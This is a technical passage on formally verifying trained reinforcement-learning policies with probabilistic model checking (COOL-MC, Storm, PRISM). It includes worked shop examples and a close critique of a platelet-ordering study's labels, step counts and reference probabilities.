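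Gross likewise argues that, for a robot that has to reach a goal without collisions, a reward can only trade collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a bound on their probability. This is true of a fixed penalty, but a designer can also limit an expected cost. If that cost is the undiscounted first-failure cost from the previous section, the limit bounds the probability of failure. A formula differs from a penalty because it sets a limit, and lower costs elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it.

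A reward for completed jobs can rate safe and unsafe policies equally, as an experiment with a simulated taxi shows. Gross had two large language models write the weights of small policy networks, with the sole aim of completing two jobs. All six networks complete both jobs with probability 1. Gross then checked whether the taxi completes them without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel, written as ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2, where ∧ means "and". Four networks satisfy the formula with probability 1 and two with probability 0.

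In another run, the language model received the fuel requirement from the start, and its first network met the requirement with probability 1. The model then revised the network to match a list of optimal actions. The share of states in which the network chose an optimal action rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. A few wrong actions are enough to violate the requirement if they occur on the taxi's route.

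A formula that only limits stockouts ignores cost, so a policy that fills the store to the ceiling every day could satisfy it. A yes-or-no result also gives a learning algorithm little guidance, because it doesn't distinguish a policy at 5.1% from one at 60% when the limit is 5%.

### When a correct formula misses the requirement

A checker can evaluate a formula correctly and still fail to check the intended requirement if a label marks the wrong states. In the perishable-stock example of the first section, a demand of nine leaves two customers without the product, but five fresh units arrive before the next morning. The model never records zero stock, so F empty does not count this shortage. If the requirement concerns customers or patients who go without, the label has to mark unmet demand.

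The unit of time may also be wrong, because a formula counts model steps. Volk and colleagues model a board game in which each round takes two steps, one for the dice throw and one for the move, and they add a separate reward to count rounds. Gross's platelet model also takes two steps per day. In such a model, F≤100 covers only 50 days, so a daily risk of 0.05% adds up to 2.5% instead of the 4.9% it would reach over 100 days. Parker adds that in some models a step has no fixed duration, and then a step bound is a poor measure of time.

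Finally, readers may take a formula to mean more than it does. ¬low U≤100 empty counts only stockouts that no low-stock state preceded. Suppose stock is low on day 3, recovers on day 4 and falls directly from high to empty on day 60. The formula doesn't count this stockout, because stock was low eight weeks earlier. To give a manager time to react, the requirement must specify a warning within the last few days before the stockout, which again takes a counter or an LTL formula.

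## From a trained network to a computed probability

A formula such as P<0.05 (F≤100 empty) applies to a Markov chain, but training produces a neural network. COOL-MC, a tool that Gross and three co-authors released in 2022, takes the trained network, a model of the environment and a formula as input. It builds the Markov chain that the network induces and passes it to Storm, which computes the probability.

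### The environment as a PRISM program

Storm reads models written in the PRISM language. A PRISM program declares variables and commands. Each command has an action name, a guard (the condition under which the action is available), and the possible results with their probabilities. The program below describes the three-state shop from the first section, except that the manager can also wait when stock is low.

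```
mdp
module shop
  stock : [0..2] init 2;   // 2 = high, 1 = low, 0 = empty
  [wait]  stock=2 -> 0.9:(stock'=2) + 0.1:(stock'=1);
  [order] stock=1 -> 0.7:(stock'=2) + 0.2:(stock'=1) + 0.1:(stock'=0);
  [wait]  stock=1 -> 0.5:(stock'=1) + 0.5:(stock'=0);
  [wait]  stock=0 -> 1:(stock'=0);
endmodule
label "empty" = stock=0;
```

Here stock' is the stock on the next day. No command allows an order when stock is high, because the storeroom has no space. A short program can describe a very large model, since one guard can cover thousands of states.

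A mistake in the PRISM program affects every result. Storm has an option that checks whether the probabilities in each state add up to one, and Volk and colleagues recommend simulating and drawing a model before checking any formula. If developers train the policy in one simulator and verify it on a separately written PRISM program, the two may differ, because COOL-MC does not require them to match. Developers can avoid this by training on the PRISM program itself, which COOL-MC can run as a simulator.

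### Building the chain state by state

Gross sets out the construction in the platelet paper:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. If the state is already in the chain, or already settles the formula, do not explore further from it.
3. Otherwise, feed the state's variables into the network and take the action with the highest score. If that action is unavailable, take the first available action in alphabetical order.
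4. Add the successors of this action to the chain, with their probabilities. Ignore all other actions.
5. Attach the labels that hold in the state.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every successor until no new state appears.
7. Pass the chain and the formula to Storm.

In the shop, exploration starts at high stock, where the only available action is to wait, which leads to high or low stock. At low stock, suppose the network gives "order" a score of 1.7 and "wait" a score of 0.4. COOL-MC adds the three successors of "order" and ignores "wait". Reaching the empty state determines whether the formula is true, so exploration ends there. The result is the three-state chain from the first section.

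The fallback rule in step 3 comes from the paper in which Gross had language models write the networks' weights, and it can change the result. Suppose the actions are order0 to order30 and the store has space for 12 more units. If the network scores order15 highest, the rule replaces it with order0, which comes first alphabetically and orders nothing. If the store's actual software cut the order to 12 units instead, the computed probability would apply to a different policy from the one in use.

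Step 2 saves work but limits what the result covers. All six taxi networks from the previous section complete two jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked them on a model with three jobs, two of the networks completed the third job with probability 0. The earlier check could not have revealed this, because exploration stopped after the second job. The result also applies only to the chosen initial state. If the shop might open with an unusual stock, the developer has to run another check from that state.

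### Probabilities within a number of steps

Let x_k(s) be the probability of reaching an empty state within k days, starting from state s. This probability is 1 if s is already empty. For any other state, x_0(s) = 0 and

$$x_k(s) = \sum_{s'} Tr(s,s')\,x_{k-1}(s')$$

After the chain moves to some state s′, k − 1 days remain. Storm starts with k = 0 and applies the formula to every state in each pass.

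| Days | From high | From low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.131 |

For example, the value for three days from high is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.021. After 100 passes it is 0.673, so this policy is far from meeting a 5% limit. The calculation also gives the probability for every shorter horizon, which is enough to plot risk against time.

The only change for an until formula is that the checker sets the value to 0 in every state that violates the first condition. For ¬low U≤100 empty, the value at low is therefore 0. The value at high is also 0, because stock in this chain cannot fall from high to empty in a single day.

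### Expected times and unlimited horizons

The expected number of steps m(s) until the first empty state is 0 if s is empty. For every other state,

$$m(s) = 1 + \sum_{s'} Tr(s,s')\,m(s')$$

This gives one linear equation per state. For the shop, these are the two equations from the previous section, whose solution is 90 days from the high state and 80 from the low state. Gross and his co-authors used the same kind of query for a policy that steers an agent past two moving obstacles. The expected time to a collision was 471 steps on a 10-by-10 grid and 546 steps on an 11-by-11 grid.

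For an eventually formula without a step limit, the equations are the same as the recursion above but without the index k:

$$x(s) = \sum_{s'} Tr(s,s')\,x(s')$$

In the shop, the equation for high gives x_h = x_l, and substituting this into the equation for low gives x_h = x_l = 1, so a stockout is certain to happen eventually. But the equations can have more than one solution. If the shop could close permanently, the equation for the closed state would be x = x, which any number satisfies. Model checkers therefore first find the states from which no path leads to the label and set x to 0 for those states.

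### What "exact" means

Papers on COOL-MC often call the computed probabilities exact, meaning only that they have no sampling error. They can still contain a small numerical error, so Gross allowed a difference of 0.0001 when he compared networks' probabilities with the best achievable one.

Rounding is one source of error. Computers normally store numbers with about 16 significant digits, and Storm's documentation warns of inaccuracies when a model contains very small probabilities. Storm can calculate with exact fractions instead.

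Stopping the recursion too early can cause much larger errors. Formulas with a step limit avoid this problem because the checker makes exactly one pass for each step. Without a limit, the formula does not set the number of passes. The usual method, value iteration, repeats the recursion until no value changes by more than a tolerance, typically 0.000001, but this does not guarantee that the values are close to the true ones.

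Suppose that each day a shop runs out of stock with probability 0.01 and closes for good with probability 0.01. The probability that it ever runs out is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, approaches 0.5 from below, and stops when a pass changes the value by less than a tolerance, here 0.000001. It stops about 0.00005 short, an error about fifty times the tolerance. If both daily probabilities are 0.0000001, the correct answer is still 0.5, but the first pass changes the value by less than the tolerance, so the method stops and returns 0.0000001.

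Such errors also occur in real tools. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP for which the correct answer is 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.000001, both returned 0.7248, and a tolerance one hundred times smaller gave 0.7497. If the event is a stockout, an answer that is too low makes the policy look safer than it is and could let it pass a requirement it violates.

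How often this matters is less clear. Baier, Klein and colleagues warn in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* that value iteration can be wrong by several orders of magnitude. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that the error has stayed within the tolerance on most case studies so far. But a user cannot tell from the output whether it has.

Sound variants of the method solve this by also computing an upper bound. Interval iteration runs the recursion from both 0 and 1 and stops when the two results are close enough. In the shop with daily probabilities of 0.01, the first pass bounds the answer between 0.01 and 0.99, and each further pass narrows the gap by 2%. This can take a long time, as on the MDP of Quatmann and Katoen, where it took about 300,000 passes.

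Their own method, sound value iteration, uses the same passes more efficiently. For each state s, let a(s) be the probability of having reached the label within k steps, and b(s) the probability that the outcome is still open. For a Markov chain, the true probability from s then satisfies

$$a(s) + b(s)\min_{u}\frac{a(u)}{1-b(u)} \;\le\; x(s) \;\le\; a(s) + b(s)\max_{u}\frac{a(u)}{1-b(u)}$$

where u ranges over all states in which the outcome is open. The fraction is the probability of eventually reaching the label if every undecided run returned to u after k steps and tried again. In the shop, there is only one open state, so both bounds equal 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 after a single pass. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives a small example in which iterating from both sides takes 682 passes and this method takes one.

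Optimistic value iteration runs the ordinary method first, then guesses a slightly higher value for each state and tests the guess with one more pass. If no value rises, the guess is an upper bound. For the shop, a guess of 0.51 gives 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.51 = 0.5098, which is lower, so 0.51 is an upper bound. A guess of 0.49 gives 0.4902, which is higher, so it fails the test. The extra time can be small. On a board game with about 22,500 states, Volk and colleagues measured 0.018 seconds for the optimistic method and 0.015 for the ordinary one, and the two results agreed to six decimal places.

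Sound methods do not protect against bugs in the checker. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) extended Storm to also output a certificate, a set of values that a much simpler program can test in a similar way. They proved the simpler program correct with a proof assistant. A certificate for a lower bound needs an additional part showing that the label is reachable.

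### Policies that choose at random

The construction so far assumes that the network always picks the same action in a given state. Policies trained with PPO instead give each action a probability, and some developers deploy them in this form. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the method to such policies. COOL-MC then adds the successors of every action with a probability above zero and weights each transition by the probability π(a|s) that the policy chooses action a:

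$$Tr(s,s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a\,|\,s)\,Tr(s,a,s')$$

Suppose the manager of the three-state shop orders with probability 0.8 when stock is low and waits with probability 0.2. The chance of moving from low to empty is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the shop starts with high stock, the chance of a stockout within three days is 0.039, and the expected time to the first stockout is 47 days.

The original version of COOL-MC replaced a randomised policy with its most likely action in each state. Here, the resulting policy would always order, which gives 0.021 and 90 days. Checking that policy would therefore underestimate the three-day risk by almost half.

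Gross and Spieker compared the two approaches on three simple games with PPO policies.

| Game and event | Likeliest action: probability, states, time | All actions: probability, states, time |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing the road | 0.7; 123; 2.5 s | 0.7; 496; 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever being hit by a falling object | 0; 8,192; 146 s | 1; 40,960; 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 0.84; 625; 1.5 s | 0.84; 15,625; 1,325 s |

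In two games the shortcut gave the same probability to two digits, but in Crazy Climber its error was as large as possible. That error is probably weak evidence of how often the climber is hit, because the formula has no time limit and even a tiny chance of a bad move at each step can add up to certainty. A limit of 100 steps would have been more informative.

Which chain to check depends on how the policy will run. The smaller chain describes the deployed policy correctly if the operator always uses the most likely action, but if the policy continues to choose actions at random, only the larger chain describes it correctly.

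Sometimes several actions are possible but have no probabilities. Gross and his co-authors give the example of a taxi whose fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. They allow every action that the network would choose at any of the three levels. This produces a small MDP instead of a chain. Storm computes the lowest and highest probabilities of the event, and the true value for the taxi lies between them.

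### The best and worst possible policy

A computed probability does not show whether a better policy was possible. To find out, Storm can calculate the lowest and highest probability that any policy can achieve, written Pmin and Pmax. It works on the full MDP and takes the best or worst action in every step of the recursion:

$$x_k(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} Tr(s,a,s')\,x_{k-1}(s')$$

for the highest probability, and the minimum for the lowest. In the shop, the chance of a stockout within three days from high is at least 0.021 and at most 0.12. Always ordering at low stock achieves the minimum, so no change to the policy could reduce this risk.

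These values help distinguish a badly trained policy from a difficult environment. In the game Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The network that Gross and his co-authors trained in 2022 falls in with probability 0.18. In the later paper, Gross computed that the best possible policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822, so nearly all of the risk comes from the ice. In Freeway, the trained policy crosses the road with probability 0.7, but Gross and Spieker found that the maximum is 1, so all of the failures are due to the policy.

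For unwanted events, the useful reference is the minimum probability that any policy can achieve. In Avoidance, Gross and Spieker report only the maximum collision probability, which is 1. Comparing this with the trained policy's 0.84 shows that a policy can do worse, but not how much of the risk a better policy could avoid.

Sometimes no network can reach the reference value, because the calculation of that value assumes that a policy sees the whole state. Volk and colleagues give an example in which another player secretly removes fruit before a board game begins. Players win with probability 0.666 if they can see the remaining fruit, and at most 0.660 if they cannot. With a step limit, the best policy may also need to know how many steps remain, which the state of an inventory model does not normally include.

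### Why the full model runs out of memory first

Storm needs every action in every reachable state to compute the best and worst values. The chain of a single policy includes only one action per state, and only the states the policy can reach. Gross and his co-authors measured the difference on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Model | Full MDP: states, transitions | Chain of one policy: states, transitions |
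|---|---|---|
| Taxi, two jobs | 8,576; 39,608 | 252; 507 |
| Obstacles, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628; 118.6 million | 1,000,000; 29.3 million |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813; 212.0 million | 1,771,561; 52.4 million |
| Obstacles, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444; 359.8 million | 2,985,984; 89.2 million |

Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP for the 10 × 10 grid. It could check the policy's chain on the first two grids but failed on the 12 × 12 one. The savings from checking only the chain vary widely between policies. The taxi policy reaches only 3% of the states, while the obstacle policy reaches about 93% on the smallest grid, so almost all of the obstacle policy's saving comes from dropping the actions it doesn't choose. Checking its chain instead of the full model allows a slightly larger grid, but grid size is still limited.

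Randomised policies save even less. In Avoidance, the randomised policy reaches all 15,625 states of the full model and keeps 58% of its transitions.

Checking a single policy can also take much longer than checking the full model. Gross and Spieker built and checked the full MDP of Crazy Climber in 0.4 seconds, but the chain of most likely actions, which has only a fifth of the states, took 146 seconds, probably because COOL-MC has to evaluate the network in every state. On the 10 × 10 grid, COOL-MC took 52 minutes to build the chain, and Storm then computed the result in less than four minutes. It is therefore worth computing the best and worst values first if the full model fits into memory.

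Better algorithms help only up to a point. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues point out in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that the popular methods can take exponential time in the worst case, whereas linear programming takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. But that size multiplies with every extra product or day of shelf life.

Storm can delay the problem by storing regular models as decision diagrams, which store repeated patterns only once. In Volk and colleagues' board game example, a decision diagram represents 44,954 transitions with 946 nodes. A network's choices may not follow a simple pattern, so the chain it induces could be harder to compress than the full model.

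### What the method requires

Network size barely limits COOL-MC, which only needs the network's output for each state. The Crazy Climber policy has two layers of 1,024 neurons. By contrast, according to Gross and Spieker, methods that translate the network into mathematical constraints scale poorly with the number of layers and neurons.

The actions have to come from a finite list, such as order sizes in whole units or four types of repair. A controller that can set a valve to any position between 0 and 100% does not qualify unless the developer restricts it to, say, steps of 5%. The check then applies only to the restricted controller.

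The policy must also be memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. A network that uses the sales of the past seven days is not memoryless if the state contains only today's stock. The developer can add the seven sales figures to the state, but if each can take 21 values, the number of possible states grows by a factor of up to 21⁷, about 1.8 billion.

Finally, the states the policy can reach must be finite in number and few enough to fit in memory. A single variable without an upper limit, such as a counter for total sales, is enough to keep the exploration running forever. The Python library that Volk and colleagues use to build models for Storm therefore stops at a maximum number of states, which the user can change. Quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or the depth of a crack, must be rounded to a finite set of values before construction starts.

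## The platelet-ordering study

Gross's platelet paper, from March 2026, applies every stage of the method to an ordering problem. It trains a policy with PPO, builds the induced chain, and computes how likely the store is to become empty or full. According to Gross, nobody had formally verified a learned ordering policy before. The paper describes the PRISM encoding in enough detail to check what the probabilities mean, and some of them cover less than their names suggest.

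### A Dutch blood bank

Platelets are blood cells that stop bleeding. They come from volunteer donors and keep for only about five days, so a blood bank that orders too many has to throw some away. Ordering too few puts patients at risk. The usual unit is a pool, which combines platelets from several donors for one transfusion.

The model originated in work on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. In *Blood Platelet Production*, Haijema, van der Wal and van Dijk combined dynamic programming with simulation and separated two kinds of demand. Cancer patients need young platelets, while surgical patients can receive platelets of any age. The bank produces no platelets at weekends, although hospitals still need them then.

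In *Simulation and OR (Operations Research) in Combination for Practical Optimization*, van Dijk, van der Sluis and colleagues (2005) explain that an exact solution was infeasible at the time because computing a single week for a bank of realistic size took on the order of 10¹⁴ operations. They therefore counted pools in groups of four, solved the smaller problem exactly, and simulated the optimal policy for 100,000 weeks to see which decisions were most common. This led them to a simple order-up-to rule. *Blood platelet production with breaks* (2009) reports that shortages at the Dutch bank fell from 1% to 0.1% and waste fell from 20% to 1%.

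### The model

Gross keeps the groups of four, so one unit in the model represents four pools. Demand averages 144 pools a week and depends on the weekday.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pools | 26 | 20 | 32 | 20 | 26 | 7 | 13 |
| Units | 6.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.75 | 3.25 |

The number of units hospitals request each day follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, and is cut off at 20 units.

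A state records the weekday, the stock in each of five age classes, the order on its way, and which of the day's two phases comes next. In the first phase, the policy picks an order size from 0 to 30 units. Stock and order together may not exceed 30 units, and at weekends the order must be zero. In the second phase, demand occurs. The bank issues the oldest units first, discards any that expire that day, and then receives the order.

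Suppose the bank opens on Wednesday with 12 units, of which three expire that evening, four arrived on Tuesday and five arrived that morning. The policy orders eight more.

| Demand | Unmet | Expired | Stock on Thursday morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

Each unit of unmet demand costs 5 and each expired unit costs 1. The model applies the expected cost over all possible demands before demand occurs. It also drops the distinction between the two kinds of patient, so everyone receives the oldest platelets.

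### Training and results

The policy network has three layers of 256 neurons. Gross trained it for 25,000 episodes of at most 200 steps each, with a discount factor of 0.99. Storm then computed the chance of reaching a state with no stock (*empty*) or with exactly 30 units (*full*), and the lowest chance that any policy can achieve.

| Figure | Value | What it tells a blood-bank manager |
|---|---|---|
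| Best average reward during training | −47.13 | The combined penalty for shortages and expired units |
| Chance of *empty* within 200 steps | 2.9% | How likely the bank is to open with no platelets at least once |
| Chance of *full* within 200 steps | 1.05% | How likely stock is to reach the model's limit at least once |
| Lowest possible chance of *empty* | 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Nearly all of the 2.9% is avoidable if cost does not matter |
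| Lowest possible chance of *full* | 0 | Some policy never reaches the limit |

The full MDP has 1,684,220 states and about 20.4 million transitions. The chain for *empty* has 5,209 states, 0.3% of the full MDP's, and 41,987 transitions. The chain for *full* is slightly smaller, with 5,115 states, because exploration stops at different states.

A manager would find the reward hard to use on its own because Gross does not split it into shortages and waste. The penalty weights do limit the possible combinations. If −47.13 is the total for an episode, it could represent 9.4 units of unmet demand and no waste, which would leave 38 patients without a transfusion, or 47 expired units and no unmet demand.

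The reward allows a rough comparison with the Dutch results. If unmet demand were 0.1% of total demand and waste were 1%, the penalty over 100 days would be about 8. The learned policy's penalty is about six times as high. The two models differ, and PPO still picks some actions at random during training, so the true gap may be smaller. But the comparison suggests this policy is also well short of the best on cost.

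### How long 200 steps last

The readings in this and the next four subsections are inferences from the published encoding, and Gross does not state them. At two steps per day, 200 steps last 100 days, or just over 14 weeks. The chain's average of eight successors per state fits two steps per day, because an ordering state has one successor under a fixed policy and a demand state has up to 21.

Training episodes probably also lasted 100 days. They did if Gross used the PRISM program as the simulator, which COOL-MC allows. In that case, a discount factor of 0.99 per step is equivalent to 0.98 per day, which gives an effective horizon of about 50 days.

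The difference between steps and days can decide whether the policy passes. Gross uses a 5% limit as an example, and the policy's 2.9% risk over 100 days is within it. If the daily risk stays constant, the total risk reaches 5% after about 174 days, 5.7% after 200 days and 10% after a year. A manager who mistook 200 steps for 200 days would approve a policy that exceeds the limit over that period.

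Gross also computed both probabilities for horizons from 150 to 400 steps. The chance of *empty* rose by an average of 11.2% of its previous value with each additional 25 steps, and the chance of *full* by 10.2%. He concludes that neither risk is more sensitive to the horizon. However, any rare event with a constant daily risk would show an average rise of about 10% per 25 steps over these horizons, because more time passes. The figures therefore provide little information about this policy, although they support the assumption of a constant risk.

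### When the store counts as empty

As in the perishable-stock example of the first section, the label misses any shortage on a day when the policy orders, because the order arrives before the model records the next state. The three units of unmet demand in the Wednesday example are therefore not counted. The store can become *empty* only after a day on which the policy orders nothing and demand uses up all the stock that would have lasted until the next morning.

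The policy can never order on Saturdays and Sundays, so the label mainly covers stockouts on Sunday and Monday mornings. It covers other mornings only if the policy ordered nothing on the previous weekday. It rarely covers Wednesday, the day with the highest demand. With 12 units in stock, the chance of unmet demand on a Wednesday is 6.4%. If the bank opened every Wednesday with 12 units and always ordered more, it would have a 60% chance of at least one Wednesday shortage within 100 days, and the label would cover none of these shortages.

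The stockouts that count are severe. If the store is empty on Sunday morning, the policy can't order until Monday, and that order arrives on Tuesday. Demand on Sunday and Monday averages 39 pools, and the bank can supply none of them. After an empty morning on any day of the week, the chance that nobody needs platelets before the next delivery is below 1%. The chance of unmet demand over the 100 days and the few days after them is therefore at least about 2.9%. The published probabilities don't show how much higher it is.

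The average reward suggests that the label leaves out most of the penalties. An empty store from Sunday to Tuesday incurs about 49 in penalties. Multiplying this by 2.9% gives 1.4 of the 47 points. Nearly all the rest must come from shortages on days with an order or from expired units.

The order of events comes from the Dutch model. *Simulation to Discover Structure in Optimal Dynamic Control Policies* (Haijema, Hendrix and colleagues, 2012) lists it as demand, shortages, ageing, removal of expired units and delivery. This order caused no difficulty there because the model counted shortages at the moment of demand. Gross's model also penalises shortages at that moment, so the policy was trained on the right event and only the label used for verification differs.

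### Full shelves and expired units

Gross describes *full* as potential wastage. A full store and wastage are related, but no unit can expire on the day that fills the store. Stock and order together never exceed 30 units, so the store reaches 30 the next morning only if the order brought the total to 30 and no unit was given to a patient or wasted that day.

Units can also expire when stock is low, so a policy could waste platelets every week without ever filling the store. In the Wednesday example, two units expire after a demand of 1, and the store never holds more than 17.

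A full store makes later waste likely. If the bank opens on Wednesday with 30 units, all of them expire by Sunday evening at the latest, and demand until then averages only 24.5, so at least 5.5 units expire on average even if the bank orders nothing more. But *full* can also follow directly from a shortage. If the store is empty on Monday and the policy orders 30 units, it is full on Tuesday whatever the demand, because there was nothing to hand out. Such cases may make up some of the 1.05%.

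The limit of 30 may not represent real storage capacity. Haijema and colleagues describe a stock limit as an artificial bound that keeps the number of states finite, and they recommend simulating the optimal policy to confirm that the bound makes no difference. On that view, a policy that reaches the limit is a reason to check the model as well as the policy.

### How much warning the manager gets

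Gross also asked how often the store runs out without first running low. The query is

$$P_{=?}\,(\textit{tinv} \ge 5\;\, U^{\le 200}\; \textit{empty})$$

where *tinv* is the total stock, and the answer is 0.015. He infers that about half of all stockouts follow a gradual decline through low stock, which would give staff time to step in.

However, as with the formula ¬low U≤100 empty, the 1.5% excludes any run with an early dip below five units, even if stock recovered weeks before the stockout. Some runs in the other 1.4% may therefore also lack a recent warning, so the chance of a stockout without a recent warning is between 1.5% and 2.9%.

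A recent warning can also come too late. If stock falls to three units on Saturday, the next order arrives on Tuesday. Within the model, the last decision that can prevent a stockout on Sunday or Monday is the order on Friday, so a useful query has to look at the stock when the policy could last order. The modeller can add a variable *last*, which the demand step sets to that morning's stock on weekdays and leaves unchanged at weekends. The query

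$$P_{=?}\,(\neg\textit{empty}\;\, U^{\le 200}\; (\textit{empty} \wedge \textit{last} \ge 5))$$

then gives the chance that the first stockout comes after a last ordering day on which stock still looked safe. Five units may be too low a threshold for Fridays, since weekend demand alone averages five.

### One best policy or two

Gross attributes both lowest values, 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ for *empty* and 0 for *full*, to "the optimal policy". The standard calculation finds the minimum for one event at a time, so the two values more likely come from separate optimisations. A value of 0 for *full* is not enough to make a policy good. A policy that never orders anything also achieves it, provided the store does not start full, but the store would run out within days.

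Limiting stock and order together to 29 units in the PRISM program would show whether one policy can both prevent the store from becoming full and keep the chance of *empty* very low. The store could never become full under this limit, so it would be enough to compute the lowest chance of *empty* in the restricted model. That chance would probably still be tiny. With around 25 units in stock on Saturday, having one unit less makes it about five times as likely that weekend demand uses up everything, which would put the minimum on the order of one in a billion.

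So a single policy can very likely avoid both events almost completely, but that does not make it a good policy. Suppose the bank orders one unit a day from Monday to Thursday and on Friday orders enough to bring the total to 29. Every weekday order prevents an *empty* state the next morning. The bank opens on Saturday with at least 25 units, and the chance of using them all over the weekend is less than one in a billion. By both labels, this policy is far safer than the one Gross trained. Yet after the first week, the bank never has more than four units on a Friday morning, when demand averages 6.5, so patients go without platelets on more than three Fridays out of four.

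The lowest values are also calculated without regard to cost, which PPO was meant to minimise. A fairer reference would be the lowest-cost policy, checked with the same formulas. The model is small enough for this, since Haijema and colleagues report that they can compute an optimal policy in reasonable time for up to a few million states.

In their own simulation of 100,000 weeks under the cost-optimal policy, Monday stock stayed between 4 and 17 units, and the store was never empty on a weekday morning. It can't have been empty on a Saturday or Sunday either, because nothing arrives between Saturday and Monday morning. A risk of 2.9% per 100 days would produce about 200 stockouts in that time. Their version includes both kinds of demand, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a policy can keep costs low and still almost never let the store run out.

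### Formulas for unmet demand and expiry

The state after a demand step does not record how much hospitals requested, so no label on the existing variables can mark unmet demand. The modeller has to add two yes-or-no variables and set them in the demand step. For each possible demand k, the PRISM update gains two assignments:

```
(short' = (k > tinv)) & (waste' = (x1 > k))

label "unmet"   = short;
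label "expired" = waste;
```

Here x1 is the number of units on their last day. Because the bank issues the oldest units first, demand cannot exceed the total stock and also fall short of x1, so the two variables are never both true. Adding them therefore at most triples the number of states. The network must not receive the new variables as inputs, since it was trained without them.

The requirements then become

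$$P_{<0.05}\,(F^{\le 200}\ \textit{unmet}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{=?}\,(F^{\le 200}\ \textit{expired})$$

If the run begins with an ordering step, the 200th step is the demand on day 100, so both formulas cover exactly 100 days of demand.

The second probability may be close to 1, because even a good policy occasionally discards a unit. A manager would learn more from the chance that, say, five or more units expire on one day, which only requires changing the assignment to (waste' = (x1 − k >= 5)). A threshold is also more useful for unmet demand if the bank can borrow a few pools from a neighbour but not 20.

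Expected totals would also help, and these need no new variables. The program already calculates the expected shortage and the expected waste in every demand state in order to set the penalty. PRISM's property language supports costs and rewards, so the modeller can define each quantity as a reward of its own and request its total over 200 steps:

```
R{"shortage"}=? [ C<=200 ]
R{"outdating"}=? [ C<=200 ]
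```

Multiplying the first result by five and adding the second gives the expected penalty for the policy as checked, without the random actions of training. The calculation would also show how much of the 47 points comes from patients who went without platelets.

### What the study establishes

With the model's starting stock and demand rates, this policy has a 2.9% probability of leaving the store without platelets on at least one morning within 100 days. The result covers all 5,209 states in the chain and has no sampling error. The points above concern what *empty*, *full* and a step represent, not whether the calculation is correct. They matter most to anyone who wants to use the figures in a hospital.

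The comparison with the best possible policy also shows that almost every empty morning under the learned policy was avoidable, which the average reward does not show. A manager who saw only the 2.9% probability might have accepted it as unavoidable for a perishable product with uncertain demand.

Simulation could have estimated the 2.9% almost as well. About 28,000 runs of 100 days would give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and training used nearly that many runs. The reference value of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ is too small to estimate by simulation, because it corresponds to one stockout in about three billion runs.

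The study also shows that model checking is practical for this kind of problem. Gross ran everything in 16 GB of memory, and he repeated the check with individual inputs removed from the network and with one order size replaced by another. The policy's chain was so small that repeating the check with different labels should take little effort. A blood bank could replace the label *empty* with *unmet* to find out how often patients would go without platelets.

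## Finding out why a policy reaches unsafe states

The platelet policy has a 2.9% chance of reaching an empty store within 100 days, but this figure does not show which decisions lead there. A developer can look for the reasons by changing one thing about the policy or its inputs, rebuilding the induced chain, and recomputing the probability. Any difference, however small, comes from the change, because the model of the environment stays the same and the computation has no sampling error.

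### Four kinds of change

| Method | What the developer changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Removes one input from the network | Does the policy need this input? |
| Coarsening | Rounds an input to a few values | How precise must the input be? |
| Remapping | Fixes an input or swaps its values | How do decisions depend on this value? |
| Action replacement | Swaps one action for another wherever the policy chooses it | How much does this action matter? |

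*Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) introduced pruning as a safety test. The first layer of a network multiplies each input by a set of weights. Setting all of an input's weights to zero removes that input, which has the same effect as giving the network a zero for it in every state.

The three-state shop shows why this matters for interpreting the results. The stock input is 2, 1 or 0, and the policy has a choice only at low stock, where the input is 1. Suppose the network gives "wait" a score of 0.4 and "order" a score of 2 × stock − 0.3, or 1.7 at low stock. The policy then orders, and the chance of a stockout within three days is 0.021. Pruning the stock input lowers the score for "order" to −0.3, so the policy waits and the chance rises to 0.12, which makes the input look vital.

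But a second network could give "order" a score of 1.7 regardless of stock, and pruning would change nothing. This network makes the same decision as the first in every state where a decision occurs, yet the test gives opposite results for the two because it measures how each responds to an input of zero, which never occurs when a decision is made.

Gross and Spieker pruned one input in each of five simulated environments. Removing the input x in the Avoidance game had the largest effect, cutting the chance of avoiding a collision for 100 steps from 0.68 to 0.25. Without one coordinate of the passenger's location, the policy in the taxi model still completed two jobs with probability 1.

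Coarsening and remapping leave the network intact and change only its inputs. If a state consists of the input of interest i and everything else q, the altered policy is

$$\tau(q, i) = \pi(q, \mu(i))$$

where μ replaces each value of i with another. Gross and his co-authors used this to test a taxi whose policy receives every fuel level from 6 to 10 as 6. The taxi still burns real fuel, because the change affects only the policy's input.

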